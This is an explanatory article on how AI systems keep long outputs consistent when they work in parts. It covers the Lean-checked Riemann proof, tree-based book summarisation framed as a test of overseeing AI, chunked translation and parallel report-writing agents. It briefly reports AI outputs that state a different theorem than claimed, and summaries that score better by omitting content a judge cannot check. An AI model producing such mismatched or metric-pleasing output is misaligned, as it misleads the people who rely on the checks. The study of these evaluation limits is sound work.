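The strictest records are in formal mathematics, where every entry is exact and a computer checks every use of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, instead of writing a paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Its main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, mostly definitions and smaller theorems, according to the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

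Every theorem in Lean has a name and an exact statement. Suppose someone has proved a lemma (a small theorem used as a step in a larger proof) that every even number greater than 2 has a certain property. Lean accepts a later proof that applies the lemma to a number $n$ only if that proof also shows that $n$ is even and greater than 2. Anyone who uses the lemma needs to read only its statement, even if its proof is 10,000 lines long.

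This avoids the problem with pairs. The checker compares each declaration only with the ones it cites, down to three standard axioms, so no one has to compare the roughly 1.1 trillion pairs that the 1.48 million declarations form. As long as those axioms are consistent, no two theorems in the proof can contradict each other, however far apart they are. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one independent checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour. Checking the parts is enough here because the statements contain everything that one part may assume about another.

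Lean also keeps track of promises. An author can leave a proof unfinished, mark the gap with a placeholder and carry on as if the result were proved. The placeholder then appears in the list of axioms for every theorem that depends on it. Rubinstein found only the three standard axioms in that list, so the proof has no gaps marked this way.

The published accounts of the Riemann proof don't establish that many copies of Claude wrote it in pieces, so they don't show that Lean kept the work of many copies consistent. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of advances in the mathematics from October 6 to November 16. Neither explains how many copies wrote the files or what each copy could see.

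Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The first attempts failed even though Lean was checking the proofs for false steps, because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements separate from the proofs. The agents used this shared graph to see which steps were missing and choose what to prove next. They also searched plain-language descriptions of the statements for results they could reuse.

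Exact statements also prevent the cycle of corrections that can arise between the sections of a report. In Lean, a new proof of the same statement can't invalidate anything that cites that statement. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026) counted more than 6,000 changes to the Riemann proof within a week, at up to 460 an hour. Researchers at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that its main theorems are identical to those in the original.

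Prose has no such links between its parts, so nothing connects the 120 seats in section 2 of the ferry study with the 180 in section 7. A writer could imitate Lean by defining a quantity called `seats` once and having every section refer to it by name, as in a spreadsheet. This would be worth doing for a report's main figures. But section 7 could still define its own quantity, `capacity`, as 180, and a program would treat the two numbers as unrelated unless someone who knew they described the same boat linked them. Most sentences are also less exact than a seat count. They use words like "usually" or "about", they rarely list the earlier claims they depend on, and no mechanical rule settles whether they follow from those claims.

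Even in mathematics, people have to check that a formal record means what it is supposed to mean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Computers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the given statement and that the proof is valid. The communities rely on expert readers to confirm the fourth, that the given statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

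The result of that reading can depend on a single symbol. The release also covers a generalised hypothesis about where certain related functions equal zero. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that two of the release's formal statements need a strict inequality to exclude known zeros in other places. With "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", the statements would be false. A false statement can't have a valid proof, but it is possible to prove a true statement that differs from the intended one. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

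### What a record misses

Records of stories and reports can have wrong entries too, and their checks are weaker. Suppose the program that extracts facts from the ferry study records 102 seats instead of 120. When section 7 correctly gives 120, the check reports a contradiction, and the repair step changes the number to 102. Later sections then agree with the record, and section 2, which has the correct number, looks wrong. ConWriter lets only accepted scenes update its memory, which keeps out bad scenes, but a fact from an accepted scene can still be recorded incorrectly.

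Sometimes a text contains a false statement that the extractor records as fact. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, Stapleton introduces Beryl as his sister, and she later turns out to be his wife. If the entry is "Beryl is Stapleton's sister", a checker will flag the revelation as an error. The entry has to be "Stapleton claims Beryl is his sister". Reports need the same care with a company's forecast or a disputed estimate, which can easily be recorded as a plain fact.

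Some facts never reach the record. To catch a contradiction, the system has to extract the original fact, retrieve it when it is needed and detect the conflict. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the check catches only 73% of contradictions ($0.9^3$). Storing and retrieving everything would raise the first two rates but bring back the long, cluttered context that the record is meant to replace. The extractor therefore has to predict which details will matter later.

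Guessing which details will matter later is especially hard with foreshadowing. Yun and colleagues kept a set-up in their data only if a reader could recognise it as foreshadowing in hindsight, and GPT-4.1 could see the whole summary when it picked out such set-ups. A system writing a new story has to notice the boot before any payoff exists and make up the trigger and payoff itself, so its record of set-up, trigger and payoff is really a plan. Planning first may be better, because an author who puts a boot in the story for a reason already knows that it matters.

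A contradiction can also go unnoticed when the record contains all the relevant facts. Suppose the ferry study says in section 3 that there will be one boat, in section 4 that a crossing takes 25 minutes, and in section 6 that a ferry will leave each terminal every half hour. These can't all be true, because one boat needs at least 50 minutes to get back to where it started. But no two of them contradict each other, so a checker that compares a new sentence with one entry at a time will accept all three.

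Implicit commitments are harder still. A detective novel has to reveal the culprit even if no sentence promises it, and a report's title can imply a promise that the introduction never repeats. Yun and colleagues designed their method for explicit set-ups, and only 1.7% of those in their data are symbols. Lean doesn't help either, because unused theorems don't make a proof invalid, whereas a mystery that never explains a clue lets its readers down. The Fermat project proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Alpöge himself bets that most of the Riemann proof is unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

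A document can drift from a commitment even when the record includes it. The ferry study's record could include the line "this study is about commuters", and ConWriter's static memory has a place for instructions like that. But a section that gives tourists slightly more space than the one before doesn't clearly violate that line, so the study can shift toward tourists one section at a time.

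## Books summarised and translated part by part

A record of a story leaves out details that didn't seem likely to matter when the record was made. Summaries of whole books have the same problem, which researchers encountered early because the first large language models could process only a few pages at a time.

### A tree of summaries

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained it to summarise entire novels part by part. The project was mainly an early test of decomposition-based oversight. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents it as a test of ways to supervise AI on tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate. The labellers, who supplied the feedback, needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another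 hour to summarise it. When the work was divided, a single task took them less than a fiftieth of that time.

A program first cuts the book into about 200 passages of 600 tokens each, and the model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary remains, usually after four levels. At each step the model also gets the preceding summaries from the same level, as many as fit. The final summary has at most 384 tokens, which makes it more than 300 times shorter than a typical book. A detail appears in it only if the model keeps that detail at every level.

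The researchers trained the model on summaries that labellers wrote and on labellers' choices between pairs of model summaries. Labellers had the passage itself at the bottom of the tree, but higher up they had only the model's summaries from the level below. At every level, the researchers instructed them to judge a summary against its direct input, not against the book.

The model misread a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage could reasonably accept that. One level up, the marriage proposal is part of the input, so a summary that repeats it counts as accurate under the rules, and one that omits it may lose marks for missing an important event.

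To evaluate the final summaries, the researchers needed people who had read the books, so two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5. Some human summaries also got these scores, but on average the model's were far worse than the human ones. They also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any of the individual tasks in the tree.

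Wu and colleagues attribute that gap to errors that accumulate from level to level. Some of the gap may come from the judges, since a person who has read the book can spot more faults. That would be no better for oversight, because the people who gave the local ratings would have missed those faults.

More feedback on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that combines them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The researchers couldn't fully explain this, but one possible reason is that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the supervision was least reliable for summaries that combined other summaries.

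The finished summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The paper also acknowledges that dividing the task may be "fundamentally limiting" for books in which an early detail becomes important only later. Sir Henry's missing boot in *The Hound of the Baskervilles* is the sort of detail that a summary of one passage would leave out. A slow build-up of love or resentment is even harder to capture, because each sign of it may be too small to include in any chapter summary, even if the feeling is a main theme of the book.

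A small experiment in the appendix suggests that the passages often contained the missing information. The researchers checked the final summaries against 100 questions about books and film scripts, and the summaries fully answered 10. When the researchers included the question in the prompt at every step of the tree, the result answered 29. The sample is small and the researchers marked the answers themselves, but the result makes sense, because a model that reads one passage can pass on the right detail if it knows what to look for. Someone summarising a mystery part by part doesn't yet know which details will matter.

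The researchers would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text whenever the summaries confused them. They didn't try it, partly because the model's context window was too short.

### Merging many summaries or updating one

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of tree, called hierarchical merging, with incremental updating, in which the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single running summary, compressing it when it gets too long. Incremental updating produced less coherent summaries, even though it always gives the model some account of what came before.

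GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books, averaging 190,000 tokens, by both methods. Four annotators read the summaries, but not the books, and marked whatever confused them. They marked 840 errors in the updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The updated summaries had more sentences, so the number of errors per 100 sentences is a fairer comparison.

| Type of error | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|
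| Unexplained person, object or place | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event with key details missing | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Faulty or ambiguous language | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Contradictions are rare, and the two methods produce them at nearly the same rate. More than half of the errors in each column are omissions. For example, one summary mentions that "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to something called Arrivalism but omits the information needed to make sense of this, so the annotator asked who the man was.

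Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 do the annotators' job. For a summary $S$ with $n$ sentences, the score is the share of sentences in which the judge finds no error:

$$\text{BooookScore}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [\text{no error in } s_i].$$

People who checked the complaints agreed with 78.2% of the judge's and 79.7% of the human annotators'. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1% for merging and 82.5% for updating, and Claude 2 scored 91.1% and 78.6%. Claude 2 could also take chunks of 88,000 tokens, which raised its updating score to 90.9%, just above its merging score of 90.3%. An average book then needs three chunks instead of 93, so the lower updating scores with small chunks probably came mostly from rewriting the summary so many times.

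A summary can get a better score on this measure by leaving things out. With the large chunks, Claude 2 omitted the whole story of the first generation from its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family. The judge doesn't have the book, so it can't detect the omission, and the missing characters can't make the summary confusing. GPT-4's summary of the same novel got one character's parentage right in one place and wrong in another, an error that a careful reader could find without the book.

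The annotators preferred updating for its level of detail, by 83% to 11%, but merging for its structure, by 59% to 35%. Overall, they preferred merging by only 54% to 44%.

### Models that can read the whole book

The version of GPT-4 in that study had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so it had to read books in chunks. Chunking is now optional for most books. Studies from 2025 disagree about whether it is a good idea, and the length of the text seems to explain much of the disagreement.

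Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, used Llama 3.1 to summarise 194 recent books. They measured how well the facts in each summary matched those in a summary written by an expert. The larger model scored 42.2 with merging and 35.2 in a single pass. But the average book had about 133,000 tokens and the model's context window held only 128,000, so the single pass never reached the end of many books. On a measure that compares the summary with the book itself, the two methods scored almost the same, 57.8 and 57.9.

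The best version passed sentences from the book up the tree along with the summaries, much as the 2021 team had wanted to do for its labellers. This raised the score for matching facts to 45.6. In a manual check of summaries of one novel, 72.7% of the claims in this version's summary were correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging and 60.0% for the single pass. These percentages are consistent with about 22 claims per summary, so the improvement over plain merging may be three claims.

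Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to think about the trade-off. They write the share of the ideal score that a divided system retains as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{merge}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The last factor falls when the models make mistakes on their own chunks, and the middle one falls when the merging step combines good partial results badly. The first factor covers what would be lost even if both steps worked perfectly. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9 and the other 5, 6 and 7. If each model correctly reports the second-smallest number in its chunk, the merging step receives 8 and 6, but the right answer is 5. Asking each model for its two smallest numbers fixes this. Nobody can write such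 an exact instruction for a novel, because it would have to list in advance the details that the ending will make important.

In tests on texts of 128,000 tokens, splitting them into chunks improved summaries and answers to questions, because the models handled short inputs much better than long ones. Splitting did badly at identifying a masked character in a script from dialogue spread across the text. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference. The summary scores measure wording shared with a reference summary, so a summary could contradict itself and still score well.

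The result reverses on short texts. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on five collections of texts, with average text lengths of about 800 to 7,600 words. On all five, an automatic checker rated the summaries produced by merging and by updating as less faithful to the source than those from an ordinary single prompt. Updating tended to preserve the first or last document and neglect those in between.

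Splitting therefore seems to help when a text is too long for the model to handle well, and to do harm otherwise. Newer models can handle longer texts, so the length at which splitting starts to help has probably increased. But all three studies used models from 2024, so their results don't show what that length is now.

Giving a model the whole book at once doesn't guarantee a complete summary either. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full text of 25 classics and compared the resulting summaries with ones the same models wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually more complete. For *Ulysses*, however, the summaries from memory did better in most of the comparisons, and some of Gemini's summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete even though it had room to write more. A chunked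 method, which they didn't test, would at least have produced a summary of every canto.

Someone who checks a summary also needs a wide view of the book. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well models find errors in summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of a novel. The test requires models to compare chapters instead of checking each fact locally.

### Translating a book in chunks

A translator doesn't have to decide which details to keep, but a translation is about as long as the original, so a novel of more than about 70,000 words doesn't fit into a single response even from current models. Models also sometimes skip sentences when they translate a whole document at once, according to *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with language models. Translating in smaller pieces makes skipping less likely, but the pieces then have to be consistent with each other. *New Trends for Modern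 Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists key terms, pronouns and tone as particular problems.

Suppose a model translates an English detective novel into German in four chunks. In chunk 1, the inspector meets Dr Hale, and the narrator mentions "her bag". The translation uses *die Ärztin*, a female doctor, and the two address each other with the formal *Sie*. In chunk 2, a servant says, "The doctor left before midnight." Nothing there indicates the doctor's sex, so the translation uses the default, the masculine *der Arzt*. In chunk 3, the inspector and the doctor chat like old friends, and the translation switches to the informal *du*. In chunk 4, they go over the evidence, and the translation returns to *Sie*.

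An editor who compared any one chunk with the English would find nothing to correct. But readers of the German book will encounter a female doctor and an unidentified man who left the house before midnight, and they will probably suspect him. They will also read the return to *Sie* as a deliberate snub that isn't in the original.

One simple measure of consistency is the share of pairs of occurrences of a term that have the same translation. If a term occurs $k$ times and the translation uses version $j$ for $c_j$ of them, this is

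$$C = \frac{\sum_j c_j(c_j-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

If "doctor" occurs 15 times, ten times as *Ärztin* and five times as *Arzt*, then $C = (90+20)/210 = 0.52$. A program that computes this has to recognise grammatical endings. In an example from *GRAFT* (2025), a translation system that records how it has translated each name, the German sentence contains "Vereinigten Staaten" but the record has the basic form "Vereinigte Staaten". A letter-by-letter comparison would wrongly report an inconsistency. The measure also can't distinguish a right choice from a wrong one. A translation that uses *Arzt* all 15 times gets a perfect 1, even though it wrongly refers to Dr Hale as a man.

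*Loong* (2026) gives a language model the entire source, a reference translation and the system's translation, and has it score terminology and style separately from 0 to 100. The scores can reflect the switch between *Sie* and *du*, which a count of terms misses, but they don't show where the problem is.

A glossary fixes the translations of important terms before the work starts, so that every part uses the same ones. The translation system in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) has a context window of only 8,192 tokens. It splits documents into chunks of about 500 words and gives each chunk only the glossary entries that occur in it, so that irrelevant entries don't interfere with the translation. Following a glossary strictly can produce awkward results, however. One English text mentions a "steel wheel (or steelie)", and the glossary has the same Polish term for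 both, so the translation reads "koło stalowe (lub koło stalowe)", which means "steel wheel (or steel wheel)".

A later step edits the chunks, and the system accepts an edit only if it raises an automatic quality score without lowering the accuracy of terms across the document. It would presumably also reject the obvious fix for the steel wheel, which is to use a colloquial Polish word for "steelie", because that word isn't in the glossary.

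A memory, by contrast, grows during the translation, so the chunks have to be translated in order. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026) supplies each new chunk with the terms established so far, a summary of 50 to 150 words and the text of the previous chunk. The only evidence that this helps is an informal observation that recurring names came out correctly. In the detective novel, such a memory would probably prevent the invented male doctor, because *Ärztin* would be on the list of terms before the servant speaks. It might not keep the forms of address consistent. If 20 chunks separate two conversations between the same people, the previous chunk won't help, and a short summary is unlikely to mention that they call each other *du*.

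A memory also makes the first choice of word hard to change. If the novel didn't reveal that the doctor is a woman until chunk 30, the memory would keep the masculine *Arzt* in the first 29. Correcting those chunks takes an edit of the whole translation. *Beyond the Sentence* describes a version of this edit in which one model translates the sentences independently and another edits the joined text, which gave significantly better results than direct translation.

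## Research reports whose sections are written in parallel

Unlike the chunks of a translation, which all come from the same book, the sections of a research report can draw on different sources, because each writer may search the web separately. Two writers who follow the same outline can report different figures for the same quantity, each citing a reputable source. Developers disagree about whether parallel writing is worth that risk.

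### Why LangChain went back to one writer

*Open Deep Research* (2025) explains why LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, stopped using parallel section writing in its research report system of the same name. In earlier versions, separate agents wrote the sections in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were "disjoint" because the agents weren't well coordinated. LangChain kept the parallel agents for the research and had a single model call write the whole report at the end.

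In the new design, a supervisor agent splits the request into sub-topics and assigns an agent to each. Each agent searches the web, then writes a detailed answer with sources, leaving out failed searches and irrelevant pages. If the answers have gaps, the supervisor orders more research. A final model call then writes the report in one pass, using all these answers and a brief that restates the user's request.

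The research stayed parallel because a single agent did worse on requests with several sub-topics. LangChain's example is a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. A single agent had search results about all three companies in its context at every step, and it tended to run fewer searches on each topic.

This design also has a weakness, because the writer can compare all the answers with each other but doesn't have the pages they came from. It therefore has little basis for choosing between two answers that give different figures for the same thing. It also can't notice a conflict if an agent left out the detail that would have revealed it.

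LangChain gives no measurements, so its case against parallel writing rests on one developer's experience with mid-2025 models. That experience is still some evidence, since LangChain had built the parallel version and presumably wanted it to work.

### Parallel writing with a shared plan and a global edit

The Chinese delivery company Meituan made the opposite choice. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a system in which the agent that researches a section also writes it, so the evidence goes into the text without first being summarized for another writer. To keep the sections consistent, the system plans the report in detail before writing and edits the whole report afterward.

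Three planners search the web independently, and each proposes a plan. A judge merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions and cases, and a reviser adds them. The result is a shared specification, called ResearchSpec, that lists each section's scope, its research questions, the people, works or cases to cover, and some possible sources. A program checks that the section numbers are unique and consecutive and that no required field is missing, but it can't detect overlap between the sections' assignments.

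Each researcher receives the user's request, the complete ResearchSpec and one assignment. The researcher writing section 5 therefore knows what section 2 should cover but not what it concludes. Researchers can search further within their assignments, but nobody can change the plan at this stage.

When all the sections are finished, a program joins them in order without removing overlaps. A Global Editor reads the whole draft, looks for conflicts and repetition, and decides which section should keep each piece of repeated material. It writes instructions instead of new text. Each Local Editor then carries out the instructions for its own section and can see the whole draft.

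No call has to rewrite the full report, so the output limit isn't a problem, but every Local Editor has to read the full report, which can be expensive. In the standard version, the editors also work only with facts and citations already in the draft, so they can't look up which of two conflicting figures is right.

### What the scores measure

The LongCat team tested the parts of this pipeline on subsets of two benchmarks. DeepResearchBench II has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, most of which are met if a report contains a certain fact or inference. ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, some of which deduct points. A language model scores the reports.

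| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| One planner and a reviser | 44.65 | 74.46 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| No editor | 48.60 | 78.00 |

Planning makes the largest difference. The scores fall by 4.0 and 4.7 points with a single planner and no judge or critic. In a separate test on ResearchRubrics questions, replacing a single planner's plan with one merged from several independent plans raised the share of criteria the plan fully covered from 54% to 60%, and the finished report's score from 81.7 to 85.1. A round of criticism and revision raised coverage to 63%, but the report's score fell to 84.3. Combining independent plans seems to help, but revising the combined plan doesn't clearly improve the report.

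Replacing the parallel researchers with one researcher who wrote the whole report lowered the score by 3.0 points on DeepResearchBench II and 0.7 on ResearchRubrics. The single researcher had the same plan and could use the section researchers' combined tool budget, up to an overall limit. With an older LongCat model, switching from a single agent without the pipeline to the whole pipeline had raised scores on the full benchmarks by 15.6 and 11.6 points. The ablations suggest that only a small part of that gain came from dividing the report among researchers, though the versions may have used different amounts of computation.

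In LangChain's system, many agents do the research in parallel and one writes the report. None of the four versions in the table works this way, so they don't test LangChain's choice.

The editor adds 0.1 and 1.1 points. On other subsets of the questions, one pass of the same editor changed the scores by +0.2 and −0.3, and both 95% intervals include zero. The team graded each report only once, so a difference of a point or less may well be noise.

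None of these scores measures contradictions. For example, if a criterion requires a ferry's capacity, a report that gives 120 seats in section 2 and 180 in section 7 can satisfy it, because the judge only has to find the right number somewhere. The edit could therefore have removed all the contradictions between sections, or none of them, with little effect on the score. The parallel researchers could also have covered more of the criteria while contradicting each other more often.

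Editing did remove at least one contradiction. In a report on online learning, a table listed a study with 3,348 participants in the "Arab Region", while the detailed discussion described 280 students and 50 faculty members in Jordan. The edited table matched the discussion.

The readability results fit LangChain's complaint about disjoint reports more closely. On the original DeepResearchBench, a score of 50 means a report is as good as a reference report. LongCat-DeepResearch had the highest overall score of four systems, 55.25, but scored only 49.96 for readability, behind the research products of ChatGPT (51.51) and Claude (51.35). On Meituan's own benchmark, it scored 52.99 for presentation, compared with 74.64 for ChatGPT. The team acknowledges that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. Parallel writing could cause such faults, but the systems also use different models and tools,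 so the comparison doesn't show whether it did.

To test the edit itself, the team had GPT-5.5 compare each edited report with its unedited draft. On a scale where 50 means no preference, the standard editor averaged 50. The team then gave the editor excerpts from the sources and told it to check facts. This version scored 50.4 after one round, 53.3 after two and 54.0 after three.

The benchmarks behind this average gave different results. After three rounds, the judge clearly preferred the edited reports on ResearchRubrics (62.5), but on DeepResearchBench II it preferred the unedited drafts (45.4), even though editing had raised the reports' scores on the criteria by 2.5 points. Perhaps the editors added detail that made the reports harder to read. If LongCat's reports are more coherent than LangChain's early ones were, that is probably due more to the plan than to the editing.

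### A finding that belongs in two sections

Even a good plan can't prevent all repetition, because the same evidence may be relevant to two sections. The LongCat team's worked example is a report on managing investment portfolios with AI. Its plan had 19 sections, ten of them on classical theories.

Section 1.2 covers the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends on its beta, a measure of how strongly its price moves with the market. In 1992, the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French reported that among American shares from 1963 to 1990, beta on its own explained none of the differences in average returns. This finding belongs both in section 1.2, as evidence against the model, and in section 1.5, on Fama and French's three-factor model, because it explains why they wanted a different theory.

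The Global Editor assigned the detailed account to section 1.5 and ordered a cross-reference in section 1.2. The Local Editor for section 1.2 cut the method, the stock exchanges and the years, kept the main result and added "(discussed in detail in S1.5)".

Assigning each finding to one section also reduces the risk of contradiction, because a figure that appears only once in a report can't be given two different values.

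But "S1.5" is a label from the plan, and the heading of the three-factor section in the finished report doesn't include it, so readers have to search for the details. The edit removed a repetition but introduced a defect between sections: neither the sentence in section 1.2 nor the heading of the other section looks wrong when read alone. This defect would be much easier to catch than a contradiction, because a simple program can check whether every cross-reference matches a heading.

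The plan had gaps as well. The critic noticed that it left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", a method for learning directly from data how much to invest in each asset. The reviser added the method to an existing section, and the final report covers it. Nobody noticed that the plan also left out Treynor's 1962 work on asset pricing, and the final report omits it too.

That report still scored 89 out of 100. Another, on generative AI and the labour market, scored 11. Its plan left out two studies that the criteria required. All the researchers had the same plan, and none added the studies, which appear nowhere in the report's 121,000 characters. The studies were never in the plan, so their absence isn't a dropped commitment. The standard editors couldn't have added them, since they work only with what the draft contains.

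### What other systems let a writer see

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes illustrated reports one section after another. For each section, the writer gets its part of the outline, some research notes, and the titles, summaries and subsection structure of the sections already written. It can also run new searches. At the end, a Polisher merges the reference lists and renumbers the citations and figures across the report. This prevents broken figure references, but the Polisher doesn't check the text for contradictions.

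The evaluation does. GPT-5.2 reads each finished report, counts the distinct contradictions and converts the count to a score of 10 for none, 9 for one or two, 8 for three or four, and so on. The published results are average scores, multiplied by ten, instead of counts. Each point below 10 stands for about two contradictions, so a published score of $s$ implies an average number of contradictions $N$ in the range

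$$19 - \frac{s}{5} \le N \le 20 - \frac{s}{5},$$

as long as few reports have 15 or more.

| System | Consistency score | Implied contradictions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.6 | 92.4 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Grok 4.1 DeepSearch | 89.2 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 1.3–2.3 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 84.6 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 84.0 | 2.2–3.2 |
| TVIR with Qwen3-Max | 83.0 | 2.4–3.4 |
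| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 2.8–3.8 |
| TVIR with GLM-4.7 | 80.2 | 3.0–4.0 |
| TVIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2 | 3.8–4.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in two systems. Its reports had about one and a half more contradictions on average when it wrote section by section from summaries than when it worked in Anthropic's own product. Because the model is the same, this is better evidence about method than most comparisons, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent, and the scores aren't adjusted for length. The scores also don't show how many contradictions GPT-5.2 missed.

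In Tian and colleagues' system, the parallel writers share the evidence from the planning stage, but each keeps what it finds later in its own store. This keeps irrelevant material out of the other sections. However, if the writer of section 5 finds a newer figure, the writer of section 2 keeps using the old one, and no one can catch the conflict until a reviewer reads the whole draft.

The system accepts a new version of the report only if the reviewer judges it distinctly better than the previous one. This rule prevents endless rewriting, but it could reject a version that fixes a contradiction and reads slightly worse elsewhere.

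In *SearchArt*, the chapter writers see only their own part of the outline. A program builds the reference list from stored data, so that each citation number matches exactly one source.

### What revision breaks

Any edit that rewrites a section can also damage text that was fine before. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this damage with five research agents. Each agent wrote reports, and a language model marked them against lists of criteria. A simulated user then asked for a missing piece of content, asked for a change of format, or simply told the agent to reflect on the report and revise it. The model marked the new version against the same criteria, which gives a break rate:

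$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{criteria that the new version meets less well}}{\text{criteria that the old version met at least partly}}.$$

The agents carried out more than 90% of the requests for content, but on average they broke 31% of what the report had already covered. If a report covers 20 criteria and the user asks for one more, the agent will almost always add it but weaken about six of the others. Requests about format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary, shouldn't affect the content, but the agents still broke an average of 21% of what was covered. Across all three kinds of request, each agent's average break rate was between 16% and 28%.

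Having a single writer didn't prevent this. LangChain's system, running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, had both the highest break rate, 38.6% after requests for content, and the lowest, 8.5% when told only to reflect. Chen and colleagues think specific requests may lead to more aggressive edits.

Some of these breaks may be grading errors. The LongCat team saw a judge credit an edited report for facts that were already in the unedited draft, and a judge can also deny an edited report credit for facts it kept. But such errors probably don't explain most of LangChain's 38.6%, because its figure after self-reflection was only 8.5%.

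When told to reflect, Perplexity's agent also returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. Later revisions undid earlier ones. After the first request for content, Perplexity's reports contained 90% of the requested items. After the third, they contained only 66% of all the items requested so far, although the earlier requests were still in the agent's context.

A narrower edit does less damage to the content. On a smaller set of 75 questions, Chen and colleagues had a separate model that was good at following instructions make the revisions. After requests for content, the break rate fell from 29.6% to 10.7% for OpenAI's agent and from 25.6% to 9.5% for DR Tulu, an open research agent. But in OpenAI's reports, the share of cited claims that their sources supported dropped by 30 points after revision with the separate model, compared with 22 points without it.

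A LongCat report on universal basic income shows a similar trade-off. Editing made the sections on individual pilot projects clearer but weakened the attribution of figures to sources, and the report's score fell by 1.25 points. Chen and colleagues studied five agents from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

The safest way to preserve a section is to leave it unchanged. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) describes a system for reports that need regular updates, which keeps the sections that are still valid and revises or extends the rest. The system stores the web pages behind the old report and fetches them again to check for changes. If the similarity between the old and new text of a page is below 90%, a model lists the claims that have changed.

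Chen and Bao compared consecutive versions of a report with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. With open models, the updated reports scored 0.57, compared with 0.17 for reports the agents wrote from scratch each year. The quality scores were almost the same (49.1 and 48.8), and the updates used 22% fewer tokens.

Shared wording doesn't guarantee consistency, though. Suppose someone has corrected the ferry study so that both sections use 120 seats, and a year later the operator orders a boat with 150. The update changes section 2, but the sources for the revenue forecast in section 7 are the same as before, so the system may treat that section as still valid and keep its calculation for 120 passengers. The unchanged section raises the ROUGE-L score, but sections 2 and 7 contradict each other again.

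## Contracts and specifications reviewed in parts

A contradiction like the one in the updated ferry study does no harm if a reviewer catches it in time. If reviewers miss one in a contract, the two sides may dispute which clause applies.

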